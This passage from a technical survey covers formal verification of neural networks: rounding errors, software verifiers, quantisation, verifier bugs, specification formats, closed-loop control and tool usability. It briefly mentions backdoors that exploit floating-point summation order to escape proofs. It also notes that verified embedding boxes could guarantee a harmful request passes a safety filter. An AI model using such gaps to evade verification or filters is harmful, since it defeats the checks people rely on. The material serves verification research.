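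A cruder method would work without knowing the order. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the single-precision rounding error in a sum of n products to at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this is about 0.0006. For the three-term sum above it is about 6, which easily covers both possible answers. A verifier could widen each neuron's bounds by this amount, but this would make the bounds looser in every layer. The formula would need changes for libraries that compute convolutions differently, such as with Fourier transforms.

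Ordinary training is unlikely to produce neurons that add numbers of such different sizes, so a company that trains its own networks mainly has to worry about properties that hold by a tiny margin. It can guard against that risk by proving a slightly stronger property than it needs. A company that buys a network with a proof has more reason to worry, because the supplier could have hidden a backdoor that the proof does not cover.

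### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse a network's code, usually in C, including how each operation rounds. This avoids the gap between the network's mathematical model and the program that runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property and the expected verdict. The property holds in 450 and fails in 462.

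Manino and colleagues established the verdict for functions of one variable by trying every possible 32-bit input. Other networks have an answer known by construction, or a counterexample that they could re-run. For the remaining 125 properties, which come from the neural network competition, they had to trust earlier proofs about the mathematical network.

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table gives the average over the eight tools:

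| Category | Programs | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as exponential and sine | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output changes | 108 | 9.8% | none |
| Networks that encode logic formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | none |
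| Hopfield networks, a simple recurrent design | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Control networks from the competition | 296 | 3% | none |
| Probability density networks from the competition | 35 | 0% | none |

The networks in the last two rows have 64 to 512 neurons, a size Manino and colleagues put at the upper limit of what software verifiers can handle. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 control problems, and no other tool solved any problem in these two rows. The ACAS Xu networks, which the best neural network verifiers handle easily, fall within this size range.

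CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that do not exist. On the 450 programs whose property holds, it raised a false alarm almost twice as often as it found a proof. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. The study's authors all help develop ESBMC, although they ran its competition version unchanged. ESBMC could prove very little about whole networks. In the category of networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output changes, it found proofs only for those with layers four neurons wide.

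A neural network verifier treats a whole layer as one matrix multiplication followed by ReLUs. A software verifier works in finer detail. It has to represent the rounding of every operation, often as logical constraints on individual bits, so it loses the simple linear structure that makes bound propagation fast.

The code also calls library functions such as tanh, and the tools often lack precise models of them. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's wrong verdicts on the affected programs disappeared. But CBMC then had more code to analyse, and the number of programs on which it reached any verdict fell from 169 to 57.

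Progress has been uneven. The first version of the benchmark exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, whose wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts in the 2024 version, 231 correct and ten wrong in 2025, and 114 correct and none wrong in 2026.

For now, developers can prove properties of the real program only when the network is small, although they can verify larger networks separately from the program. Software verification may still suit microcontrollers, which usually run small networks as C code. Even there, a proof about the C code holds for the deployed device only if the compiler translates the code correctly and the processor runs it correctly.

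### Quantised networks

Companies often shrink a network before deploying it by quantising it, which means storing each weight as a small whole number, typically of 8 bits, times a shared scale factor. This changes the network far more than ordinary rounding does. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and are stored as multiples of 1/127, each weight can change by up to 0.004. For a neuron with 100 inputs between 0 and 1, these changes can shift the weighted sum by almost 0.4, whereas single-precision rounding shifts it by at most about 0.0006. A proof about the original network therefore does not cover the quantised one, and the developer has to verify the version with the rounded weights.

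Quantised networks are easier to verify in one respect. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits into the available bits, so backdoors that depend on the order of addition would not work. *No Soundness in the Real World* names fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled whole numbers, as a possible route to proofs that hold after deployment, because its rounding error has a known limit.

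In a quantised network, the difficulty lies in the rounding between layers. Each layer's output is typically rounded to the nearest permitted value, which turns a straight line into a staircase. A verifier can enclose the staircase between two parallel lines one step apart. With 256 levels, the steps are small, so the bounds get only slightly looser. However, splitting on the sign of a neuron's input no longer gives an exact answer, because the output is still a staircase when the input is positive. Fewer bits mean larger steps, and binarised networks are the extreme case.

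Some hardware instead uses 8-bit or 16-bit floating-point formats, where the order of addition matters even more. Google's 16-bit format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256 if the hardware also stores running totals in that format.

### Errors in the verifiers

A proof about the mathematical network can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 results from Agate that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum had 58, ACT had 10, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. Five tools had none, including Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote.

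These counts don't reliably measure how often a tool reports false proofs, because they include faulty counterexamples and omit any false proof that no other tool refuted. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes the tool's count to a last-minute bug, since fixed, in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Rounding also makes it hard to tell which tool is right. Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the property's limits by a small tolerance. So one tool could prove a property while another reported a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region, and both answers could count as correct.

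Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that program also rounds, so its output can differ from that of the mathematical network most tools analyse.

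Verifiers can be tested more directly on networks with known counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 such networks, trained to give wrong answers at a total of 206 planted points and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the opposite and built 225 problems in which the property certainly holds. Some of the networks contain pairs of neurons that compute

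max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c), with b > c.

This difference can never be negative, but a verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately may not be able to rule out a negative value. For other problems, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and set the perturbation radius to 99.9% of that distance.

Several of the five verifiers tested reported violations that do not exist, mainly because of numerical tolerances. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 193 of the 225 properties when given ten minutes for each.

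Troxell and colleagues then set the radius slightly above the exact distance, so that the property was false. One popular verifier still reported proofs of it because it mishandled output conditions joined by "or". Such conditions are very common, since local robustness fails if any other label gets a higher score. The tool's developers have since fixed the bug.

### Checking the proof instead of the tool

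A verifier can also write out its proof as a certificate, which a separate, much simpler program then checks. For the two-neuron network with the property y ≤ 2.5, the certificate would list the three cases from the search and the inequalities that prove each one. When both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, so doubling the input limit x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover the whole region. If it uses exact fractions, the verifier's rounding errors no longer matter.

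*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) mentions a checker of this kind for Marabou, which its developers built and certified with an automated reasoning system.

The overhead grows with the search because the certificate needs an entry for every case. A certificate for Reluplex's proof of ACAS Xu Property 6 would have roughly half a million entries. The verifier would also have to store the numbers behind each bound, which it could otherwise discard once it settled the case. The competition does not yet require certificates for "proved" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

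Davis and colleagues proved part of their verifier, VERAPAK, correct in advance. VERAPAK divides the input region into smaller boxes and passes each box to other solvers. If VERAPAK lost a box, it could miss a counterexample and report a false proof. They modelled the division step in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the process always ends, that the boxes fill the whole region and that no two overlap. The model has about 100 lines of program logic and 300 lines that help Dafny complete the proof, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

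The theorem assumes that the other solvers are correct, and its geometry uses exact real numbers, whereas VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds. To link the proof to the code, Davis and colleagues tested the code on 100,000 generated regions, allowing relative differences of up to 0.0001, and found no violation of the proved properties. The algorithm they describe calculates the upper edge of one box and the lower edge of the next separately, so rounding can leave a tiny gap between them that the tests would accept.

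## Writing down what the network must do

Even a verifier that never made a mistake would need someone to write down an input set X and an output set Y. If these sets don't capture what matters about the component, the proof is of little use, however quickly the solver produces it.

Writing the specification is often ordinary engineering for a controller like ACAS Xu, whose inputs are physical quantities. But nobody can define the set of relevant inputs for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. A pedestrian can be near or far, half hidden by a van, or dressed in the same colour as the wall behind, and no single pixel value shows whether one is there.

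The missing set is called the data manifold, which Cordeiro and colleagues define as the inputs the network will encounter in operation, usually a small part of all possible inputs. Since developers can't specify this set, they approximate it with small regions around the images they have, and the resulting property is local robustness.

This leaves most of the original question open. Two people's handwritten sevens usually differ by close to 1 in at least a few pixels, where one has ink and the other has blank paper. With a perturbation radius of 0.1, the box around one seven therefore almost certainly contains nobody else's seven. Proofs for 10,000 test images cover 10,000 boxes, and the next digit someone writes will fall outside all of them. Like test accuracy, the share of test images with a proof is still a reasonable statistical estimate for new images from the same source.

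### Three classes of property

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties in use into three classes:

- Geometric properties refer only to distances between vectors near the data. Local robustness is the main example.
- Hyper-properties have to hold for any input, not just near the data. Global robustness, for instance, requires any two inputs within ε of each other to produce outputs within δ of each other.
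- Domain-specific properties rely on what the inputs and outputs mean, as Property 3 of ACAS Xu does.

Geometric properties require no knowledge of the task, so a script can generate thousands of them from a set of images. This also makes them weak requirements, since even a network that labels every picture "pedestrian" is perfectly robust.

Global robustness is closer to what a developer wants, but it is much harder to prove. It compares two runs of the same network, so the verifier has to handle two copies at once. If each copy has k unstable neurons, the worst case rises from 2ᵏ sign patterns to 2²ᵏ, and k is large because the region is the whole input space. A classifier also cannot give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs, because the label changes somewhere between a picture labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily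 close. Confidence-based robustness, a more recent property, therefore allows label changes close to the boundary.

### What a proof says about sentences

The verifier handles only vectors, even when a requirement is clear in words. One step, e, turns real objects into vectors, and another, u, turns the output of the network f into a decision. The requirement concerns the whole chain, u(f(e(object))), but the verifier checks only f. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

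Even a yes-or-no input, which the developer encodes as 0 or 1, can complicate the specification. The exact condition, "x = 0 or x = 1", gives the verifier two cases, and ten such inputs give it 1,024. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. The verifier then also has to cover values such as 0.97, which stand for neither yes nor no, and a property that holds for every valid input can fail on one of these.

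With sentences, the gap is much wider. In the safeNLP benchmark, Sentence-BERT does the job of e, and the verifier checks a small classifier on boxes in a 30-dimensional space. *NLP Verification*, the study behind the benchmark, measured how many sentences such boxes contain. It drew boxes around the vectors of known questions, generated new variants of those questions by adding typos, dropping words and so on, and counted how many of the variants fell inside any box. The proofs in this table come from ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, on classifiers with ordinary training:

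| Boxes | Questions | Boxes proved | New variants inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 | "Are you a robot?" | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Radius 0.005 | Medical | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Radius 0.05 | "Are you a robot?" | 0% | 38.47% |
| Radius 0.05 | Medical | 5% | 28.49% |
| Around variants of each question | "Are you a robot?" | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Around variants of each question | Medical | 50.09% | 28.74% |

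At the smallest radius, the medical classifier's boxes contain just 10 of the 11,209 new variants, although the classifier looks almost fully verified. In 30 dimensions, shrinking a box to a tenth of its width divides its volume by 10³⁰, so a region can easily become too small to contain much besides the sentence at its centre.

Boxes that enclose several variants of a question, as safeNLP's do, are a better compromise. With a stronger verifier and training aimed at these boxes, the proved share rose to 45% for the robot questions and 88% for the medical ones. However, the counts of new variants probably overstate how well the boxes would cover real users' questions, because the variants came from the same original questions, largely through the same kinds of changes, and real users will phrase things in ways the scripts did not produce.

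A box can also contain vectors of sentences with the wrong meaning. *NLP Verification* gives the example of a user who says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's vector is in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

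The harm from a stray sentence inside a box depends on which class the box covers. The safeNLP boxes cover only questions that a filter should catch, so a stray sentence triggers an unnecessary disclaimer. If the boxes covered sentences that the filter should let through, a dangerous request could fall inside one, and the proof would then guarantee that the filter lets it through.

A safeNLP proof guarantees that any sentence whose vector lies in the box will get the intended label, including sentences that nobody has written yet. But nobody can turn the box back into a list of sentences, so the developer doesn't know which sentences the proof covers or whether the label is right for all of them.

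### VNN-LIB and ONNX

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. On paper, local robustness takes one line:

for all x, if ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ δ.

In VNN-LIB 1.0, the same statement for a small image of a digit takes a couple of thousand lines, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. The format cannot refer to the image as a whole, so each pixel needs its own variable, lower limit and upper limit. At three lines per input, a property that varies all 150,528 inputs of VGG-16 would take about 450,000 lines, too many to check by reading. The user also has to negate the property, because the file describes a counterexample, so "label 7 always scores highest" becomes "some other label scores at least as high as label 7".

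Version 1.0 also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. To compare a network with its compressed version, a user had to merge the two into one file, so the verifier checked a file that the product never runs. Ladner and colleagues describe similar workarounds in several competition benchmarks. In one, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the input into the output. In another, a network predicts power grid settings, which must satisfy physical laws involving sines and cosines. The format supports neither function, so the designers built the laws into the network.

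*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of VNN-LIB with a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means. A query can now involve several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and refer to values inside a network. To state global robustness, the user declares a network and a copy of it, requires their inputs to be within ε of each other, and asks the solver for outputs more than δ apart. The user also marks the two as the same network, so the solver can reuse the bounds from one for the other.

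Users also have to declare a number type. A query with 32-bit floating-point numbers is about the network as a computer runs it. The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the result may then be wrong for the deployed program. The file now records which kind of proof the user asked for, though this doesn't make the proofs any stronger.

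Adoption has been quick. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and the tools handled most of these, falling back on 1.0 for anything they didn't support. Some of the old limits remain in the grammar that Roy and colleagues give. Each pixel still needs its own bounds, there is no sine or cosine, and a query cannot refer to a dataset.

A more basic problem is that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence without a formula and, for the details of several operations, refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. The developers of each verifier therefore have to decide what some parts of a file mean. If they decide differently from the developers of the software that runs the product, a valid proof can be about a different function from the one the product computes. Without a formal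 semantics, it is also impossible to prove that a verifier handles ONNX files correctly.

Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what any network format must define, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and then defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. This makes VNN-LIB precise, but someone still has to supply those definitions for ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

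### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two higher-level languages let users write a property briefly and have a compiler generate the long files. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages, compare them.

CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for specifying and proving properties of ordinary programs. The user names a network file, a dataset and a radius, and defines robustness once for the whole dataset. CAISAR can handle several networks in one property, and it can use all the leading verifiers because it compiles to VNN-LIB. However, its types don't record the dimensions of vectors and images, so it can't check in advance that the images passed to a network are the right size.

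Unlike VNN-LIB, Vehicle checks sizes in advance and addresses the embedding gap. Suppose the developers subtracted 50 from every speed and divided the result by 25 before training. A requirement for speeds above 60 then becomes x > 0.4. VNN-LIB users must convert every limit by hand, while Vehicle users write the conversion once and state the requirement in the original units.

Vehicle can also turn a requirement into a loss function for training, or export a proved property to Agda, a proof assistant, for use in a proof about the whole program. But it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine them. CAISAR seems the better fit for a team that has a finished network and wants to try many tools, and Vehicle for a team that can still influence the training and needs a proof about the surrounding system. Neither solves the pedestrian problem, since a property that refers to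 a dataset of pictures still covers only the regions around those pictures.

### Networks in a feedback loop

Requirements for a whole system are usually about what happens over time, for example that a car never hits the one in front. The network only chooses an acceleration. Whether that choice is safe depends on the physics of the car and on what the network does next. Closed-loop verification therefore treats the network together with a physical model, usually a set of differential equations:

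ẋ = g(x, u), with u = f(x) updated at fixed intervals.

The tool starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's outputs for all of them. It then computes a set containing every state the equations allow until the next update, and repeats the process from there. Any overestimate in one step carries over to the next. If each step made the set 5% too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times as wide as it should be.

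Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the yearly competition for this kind of verification. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. In one, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes, and the distance between them must stay above a safe limit for five seconds. All four tools proved this, none taking much more than three seconds. The overall results for three of them were:

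| Tool | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth tool, immrax, attempted six instances and assumed that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The other three tools proved that a controller for moving a pendulum towards the upright position meets its requirement, but under immrax's assumption it does not.

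Assumptions about people can matter just as much. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and each advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. One instance starts with the aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the two stay at least 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and refuted this for a pilot who always makes the worst permitted choice. The requirement covers every permitted choice, so the first proof, though correct, does not show that the requirement is met.

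The controllers in these benchmarks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, but tools still can't verify some instances in full. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second requirement covers 500 steps. CORA proved it only after shrinking the range of starting values to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original region. No other tool proved it. A spacecraft docking benchmark remains unsolved. Its dynamics are fairly simple, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other craft.

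The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts were essentially unchanged. The main change was that JuliaReach became several times faster on some instances. Closed-loop verification has no counterpart to VNN-LIB yet. The organisers distribute the requirements as plain text, and each team translates them for its own tool.

Another approach is to train a second network, called a safety certificate, that marks some states as safe, which avoids following the system step by step. The verifier then has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety requirement and that the next state after any marked state is also marked. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever, although the proof covers only one step. The neural network competition has a benchmark of this kind with nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. Its designers combined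 the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network so that ordinary verifiers could handle it. The proof holds for the real system only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately.

### A generator in place of the camera

None of the ARCH-COMP controllers works from camera images. One way to specify requirements on images is to replace the camera with a generative model, like the one that draws a vehicle at a requested distance. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings but have no physical meaning. The generator and controller together form a single network with these four inputs, so a developer can state a requirement for every position within a few metres of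 the centre line.

Generators can also represent changes that fall outside a box around an image. Another benchmark uses one to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, in which some pixels differ from the original by far more than a typical perturbation radius.

The proof, however, covers only images the generator can produce. For a given position and heading, the taxiway generator can vary its picture in only two ways, while a real camera also has to deal with rain, low sun, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. To extend the proof to the real camera, the developer would have to show that every real image is close enough to a generated one, which again requires a description of all real images. Tests on recorded images can make the claim more plausible, but if the generator was trained on the same recordings, a scene missing from them will be missing from the tests and probably from the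 generated images too.

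## The work of running a verifier

After writing down a property, the user has to export the network to a format the tool can read, install the tool, obtain licences, choose settings and interpret the answer. In the competition, the organisers supply finished files and the tools' developers do most of the rest. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the experience of a team at Maynooth University in Ireland that had to do all of this with other people's tools.

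### A robot car on a Lego road

The Maynooth team used a small robot car with a camera and a low-power Nvidia computer. They placed it at various points on a track of Lego road plates, took 385 pictures and marked the centre of the path in each. They then trained a network to output the two coordinates of that point, which determine how the car drives.

The network was kept small to make verification feasible. Halving the width and height of the pictures and dropping the colour reduced the input from 150,528 values to 12,544. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU and max-pooling, then three fully connected layers and a final tanh, with 234,136 parameters in total. The property to verify was local robustness, with neither coordinate allowed to move by more than δ.

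The team trained the network twice, once normally and once with the property as an extra term in the loss. The second version satisfied the property far more often when they attacked it, but they could not prove the property for either version.

They tried α,β-CROWN, NNV and DNNV. DNNV is a framework that translates a network and a property into the input formats of nine older verifiers. They got only four of the nine to install.

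| Tool | Outcome | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Unsuitable for regression without modification | User interface |
| Other verifiers in DNNV | Failed to install | Upkeep |
| BaB, Reluplex | "Unsupported computation graph" within 0.4 seconds | Architecture |
| nnenum | Generic error within a second | Architecture |
| ERAN | "Unknown" after 5 seconds | Loose bounds |
| NNV | Output bounds covering most of the image | Loose bounds |

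Bukhari and colleagues attribute the errors from BaB and Reluplex to max-pooling and tanh, which many tools cannot handle. nnenum returned an error without a reason, but it is a tool for ReLU networks, so tanh is a likely cause.

Someone with more experience in verification could have removed both the tanh and the max-pooling. Tanh always increases, so a limit on its output is equivalent to a limit on its input. To prove that tanh(z) stays between 0.1 and 0.3, the user can delete the tanh and prove that z stays between 0.1003 and 0.3095. Max-pooling can be rewritten as ReLUs, which would add 11,760 of them to the 16,064 already in this network. The team had reduced the network's size to make it easier to verify, but its operations caused the first failures.

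The installation problems arose because DNNV required old versions of Python and other packages. Its page in the public Python package index (PyPI), *Deep Neural Network Verification*, still limits it to Python 3.7 to 3.9, the last of which stopped receiving security updates in October 2025. DNNV's lead developer, David Shriver, entered the 2026 competition with a different tool, Agate.

The difficulty with α,β-CROWN probably came from its interface, since limits on two coordinates amount to four linear inequalities, which are no harder to handle than a comparison between labels. Bukhari and colleagues note that the examples supplied with verifiers mostly concern classification, so users with a regression network have few examples to adapt.

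### Bounds as wide as the picture

NNV was easier to use, and it accepted the network. For one picture, it gave these bounds on the two coordinates, in pixels:

| ε | Training | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Ordinary | 9–107 | 19–97 |
| 0.001 | With the property | 8–107 | 15–97 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1–112 | 1–112 |

The picture is 112 pixels wide, so the bounds for ε = 0.01 contain no information. Even the bounds for ε = 0.001 are useless for steering. If normalised brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

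The comparison between the two networks suggests that the wide bounds are loose, although Bukhari and colleagues take them as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The second network resisted attacks much better, yet its bounds are slightly wider. A sound bound can be wide even when the output hardly moves. The bounds may also come from AIVL, the MathWorks library, and not from NNV's star sets, because the function that the team used, estimateNetworkOutputBounds, shares its name with one in AIVL.

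### The same job in 2026

Exporting the network and writing the property have become easier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python interface that takes a network directly from PyTorch, which many developers use to train networks. The user declares the inputs and outputs, writes limits on them in a few lines and starts the solver. The interface can also return bounds on the outputs without checking a property, which suits regression.

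α,β-CROWN supports both tanh and max-pooling, so the Maynooth team would probably no longer need to modify the tool or produce an ONNX file. They might still get loose bounds, since all 12,544 inputs vary. The input region also has to be a box, and Li and colleagues spend much of their tutorial on rewriting requirements about other regions to fit.

Users who prefer files benefit from the parsers released with VNN-LIB 2.0 for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Previously, each developer wrote their own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The Python package can also convert 2.0 files to the format used in earlier competitions, according to PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* page.

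Installation has improved less evenly. Competition entries come with installation scripts, and Ladner and colleagues have now published the evaluation platform that runs them, so anyone can use it on their own server. The platform runs each tool in a container, isolated from the rest of the machine, so a company could try several verifiers without resolving conflicts between their dependencies. However, the competition version of a tool is not always the recommended one. The α,β-CROWN team provides its competition code only for reproducing the results and directs everyone else to the main version.

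### Licences

Many verifiers depend on commercial software. These are the requirements that the developers give in the 2026 competition report:

| Requirement | Tools |
|---|---|
| Gurobi | α,β-CROWN (for some benchmarks), Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright |
| Gurobi, optional | ACT, nnenum |
| MATLAB | NNV, CORA |
| Licence from CEA | PyRAT (closed source, free for academic research) |
| None listed | n2v, SuperSimple, SobolBox, Agate |

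The report's summary table omits Gurobi for Vibecheck and Bright, so users should check each tool's documentation. The seven highest-placed tools are all listed as requiring a licence. A company that already uses MATLAB or Gurobi may not mind, but others have to buy software before they know whether the verifier can handle their network.

n2v, which came eighth, is the best-placed tool without such a requirement. It is an open-source successor to NNV, rewritten in Python to work with PyTorch. It is not yet a full replacement, since it produced far fewer proofs than NNV in the competition. People who only want to try NNV can run its 2023 version online without installing MATLAB, through a link on GitHub's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* page.

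### Choosing the settings

A verifier's settings control such things as how long it searches for counterexamples and which neuron it splits next. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presents a common interface to four verifiers and lists the settings likely to affect their performance: 14 for α,β-CROWN, 24 for nnenum, 25 for VeriNet and 40 for Oval-BaB. Developers often do not document the permitted values, and some combinations crash the verifier.

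Competition entrants can see the benchmarks in advance and choose settings for each. The NNV team, for instance, adapts its method to the benchmark. Competition results therefore show how well a tool can perform when its own developers configure it. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tuning as one of their ideas for future competitions.

A program can also search for good settings by trying different combinations on sample problems and keeping the best. Spek cites earlier work in which König and colleagues used this approach to tune the integer solver inside older verifiers and build portfolios, which are sets of configurations that run side by side until one finds an answer. This cut processor time by a factor of 1.6 to 10.3.

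Spek tried to tune newer verifiers for use in such portfolios but got no meaningful improvement, partly because each trial takes so long. With 60 sample problems and a limit of 100 seconds each, testing one combination of settings can take 100 minutes, so a day may allow only 14 trials. The sample problems also differed too much for one combination to suit them all, and the tools often failed with errors. Research on tuning verifiers continues, for example in a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN.

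### Running several verifiers

Running different verifiers in parallel can help even without tuning. Spek's portfolios with default settings were up to 1.5 times faster than a single verifier and reduced time-outs by a factor of up to 1.12.

The gain depends on whether the tools solve different problems. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested this with eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using default settings as a typical user would. Each verifier had an hour per problem, and the whole study took about 16 years of processor time and one year on graphics processors. The main comparison used a perturbation radius of 0.012:

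| Problems | α,β-CROWN solved | Another tool solved |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks, handwritten digits (2,500) | 2,247 | BaDNB: 1,188 |
| ReLU networks, colour photographs (2,500) | 1,828 | BaDNB: 2,332 |
| Tanh networks, handwritten digits (600) | 319 | VeriNet: 556 |
| Tanh networks, colour photographs (600) | 497 | VeriNet: 0 |

Which tool works better depends on the images, even when the activation function stays the same. Some of these differences arise because a tool can't process certain network files, so they don't necessarily show that one method of proof is stronger. Either way, a user with one particular network has good reason to try a second tool before giving up.

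Portfolios of similar tools gain less. With an hour each, VeriNet solved 841 of the ReLU problems with photographs and Neurify solved 915. Running both for half an hour each would have solved 963.

These results come from older versions of the tools. α,β-CROWN alone settled 94% of the 2026 instances, so adding other tools could have raised its total by at most 6 percentage points. Users who run α,β-CROWN with default settings on a network its developers have never seen could probably gain more from adding other tools.

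Hardware also affects the choice of verifier. König estimated that a cloud machine with a graphics processor cost about 47 times as much per hour as a basic one. To account for this, he cut the time limit for graphics-processor tools from an hour to about 77 seconds, and they were still the most cost-effective in many cases. But Marabou, running on an ordinary processor, solved many digit problems that no other tool solved on the same budget.

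### What to do with "unknown"

The user needs the counterexample to confirm a "violated" verdict. Some verifiers do not output it by default, so the user may have to change a setting.

An "unknown" result is harder to act on because it can have several causes. With α,β-CROWN, it usually means that the initial attack found no counterexample and branch and bound ran out of time, so a longer time limit could help. With ERAN, an "unknown" after five seconds more likely means that the bounds were too loose and the tool did not split the problem, in which case a longer limit would not help.

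Giving a verifier more memory may only replace memory failures with timeouts. In König's tests, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of the 2,500 digit problems when it had 3 gigabytes. With 30 gigabytes it no longer ran out, but it still timed out on 667.

A good next step is to compare the proven bounds with the outputs an attack can reach. Suppose the Maynooth network puts the centre of the path at pixel 55, and the proven range is 9 to 107. If a strong attack can move the output only to 60, the bounds are probably loose, and a tighter method or another tool is worth trying. If it can move the output to 95, the network really is sensitive and needs retraining.

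The user can also reduce ε, or increase δ, until the proof succeeds. This always weakens the guarantee, so the user has to judge whether it still covers the changes the component will meet in operation. If it doesn't, the safety case has to rely on other evidence for the original property.

### How far a non-expert can get

Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to measure what non-experts can achieve without a specialised tool or a large computer. It settled 46% of the competition's instances, which is therefore a useful baseline. NeuralSAT settled 78%. Its developers say it needs no tuning, but it does require Gurobi and a graphics processor.

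Both figures are probably optimistic for a newcomer, because the organisers had already converted the networks and written the properties, and the tools' developers had prepared the installation.

König's study is closer to a newcomer's experience. On the 2,500 ReLU problems with colour photographs, each of the five verifiers that run on ordinary processors stopped with an error at least 1,400 times, not counting time-outs and memory failures. The networks came from the verification literature and were in ONNX format, which all five tools should support. König ran the tools through DNNV, so some of the errors might not occur in the standalone versions. But a user would then have to install and learn each tool separately, which DNNV was meant to avoid.

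## Industrial trials and what they found

Companies that try a verifier on one of their own components usually work with the tool's developers, who can modify the tool if it cannot handle the network. Published trials therefore show what verification achieves with expert help. Most of the detailed accounts come from aviation, and outcomes vary widely even within a single company.

### Two Boeing networks, two outcomes

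In 2021 Kouvaros and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, checked two Boeing networks with Venus, Imperial's complete verifier for ReLU networks. Venus turns each verification problem into a mixed-integer program and passes it to the Gurobi solver.

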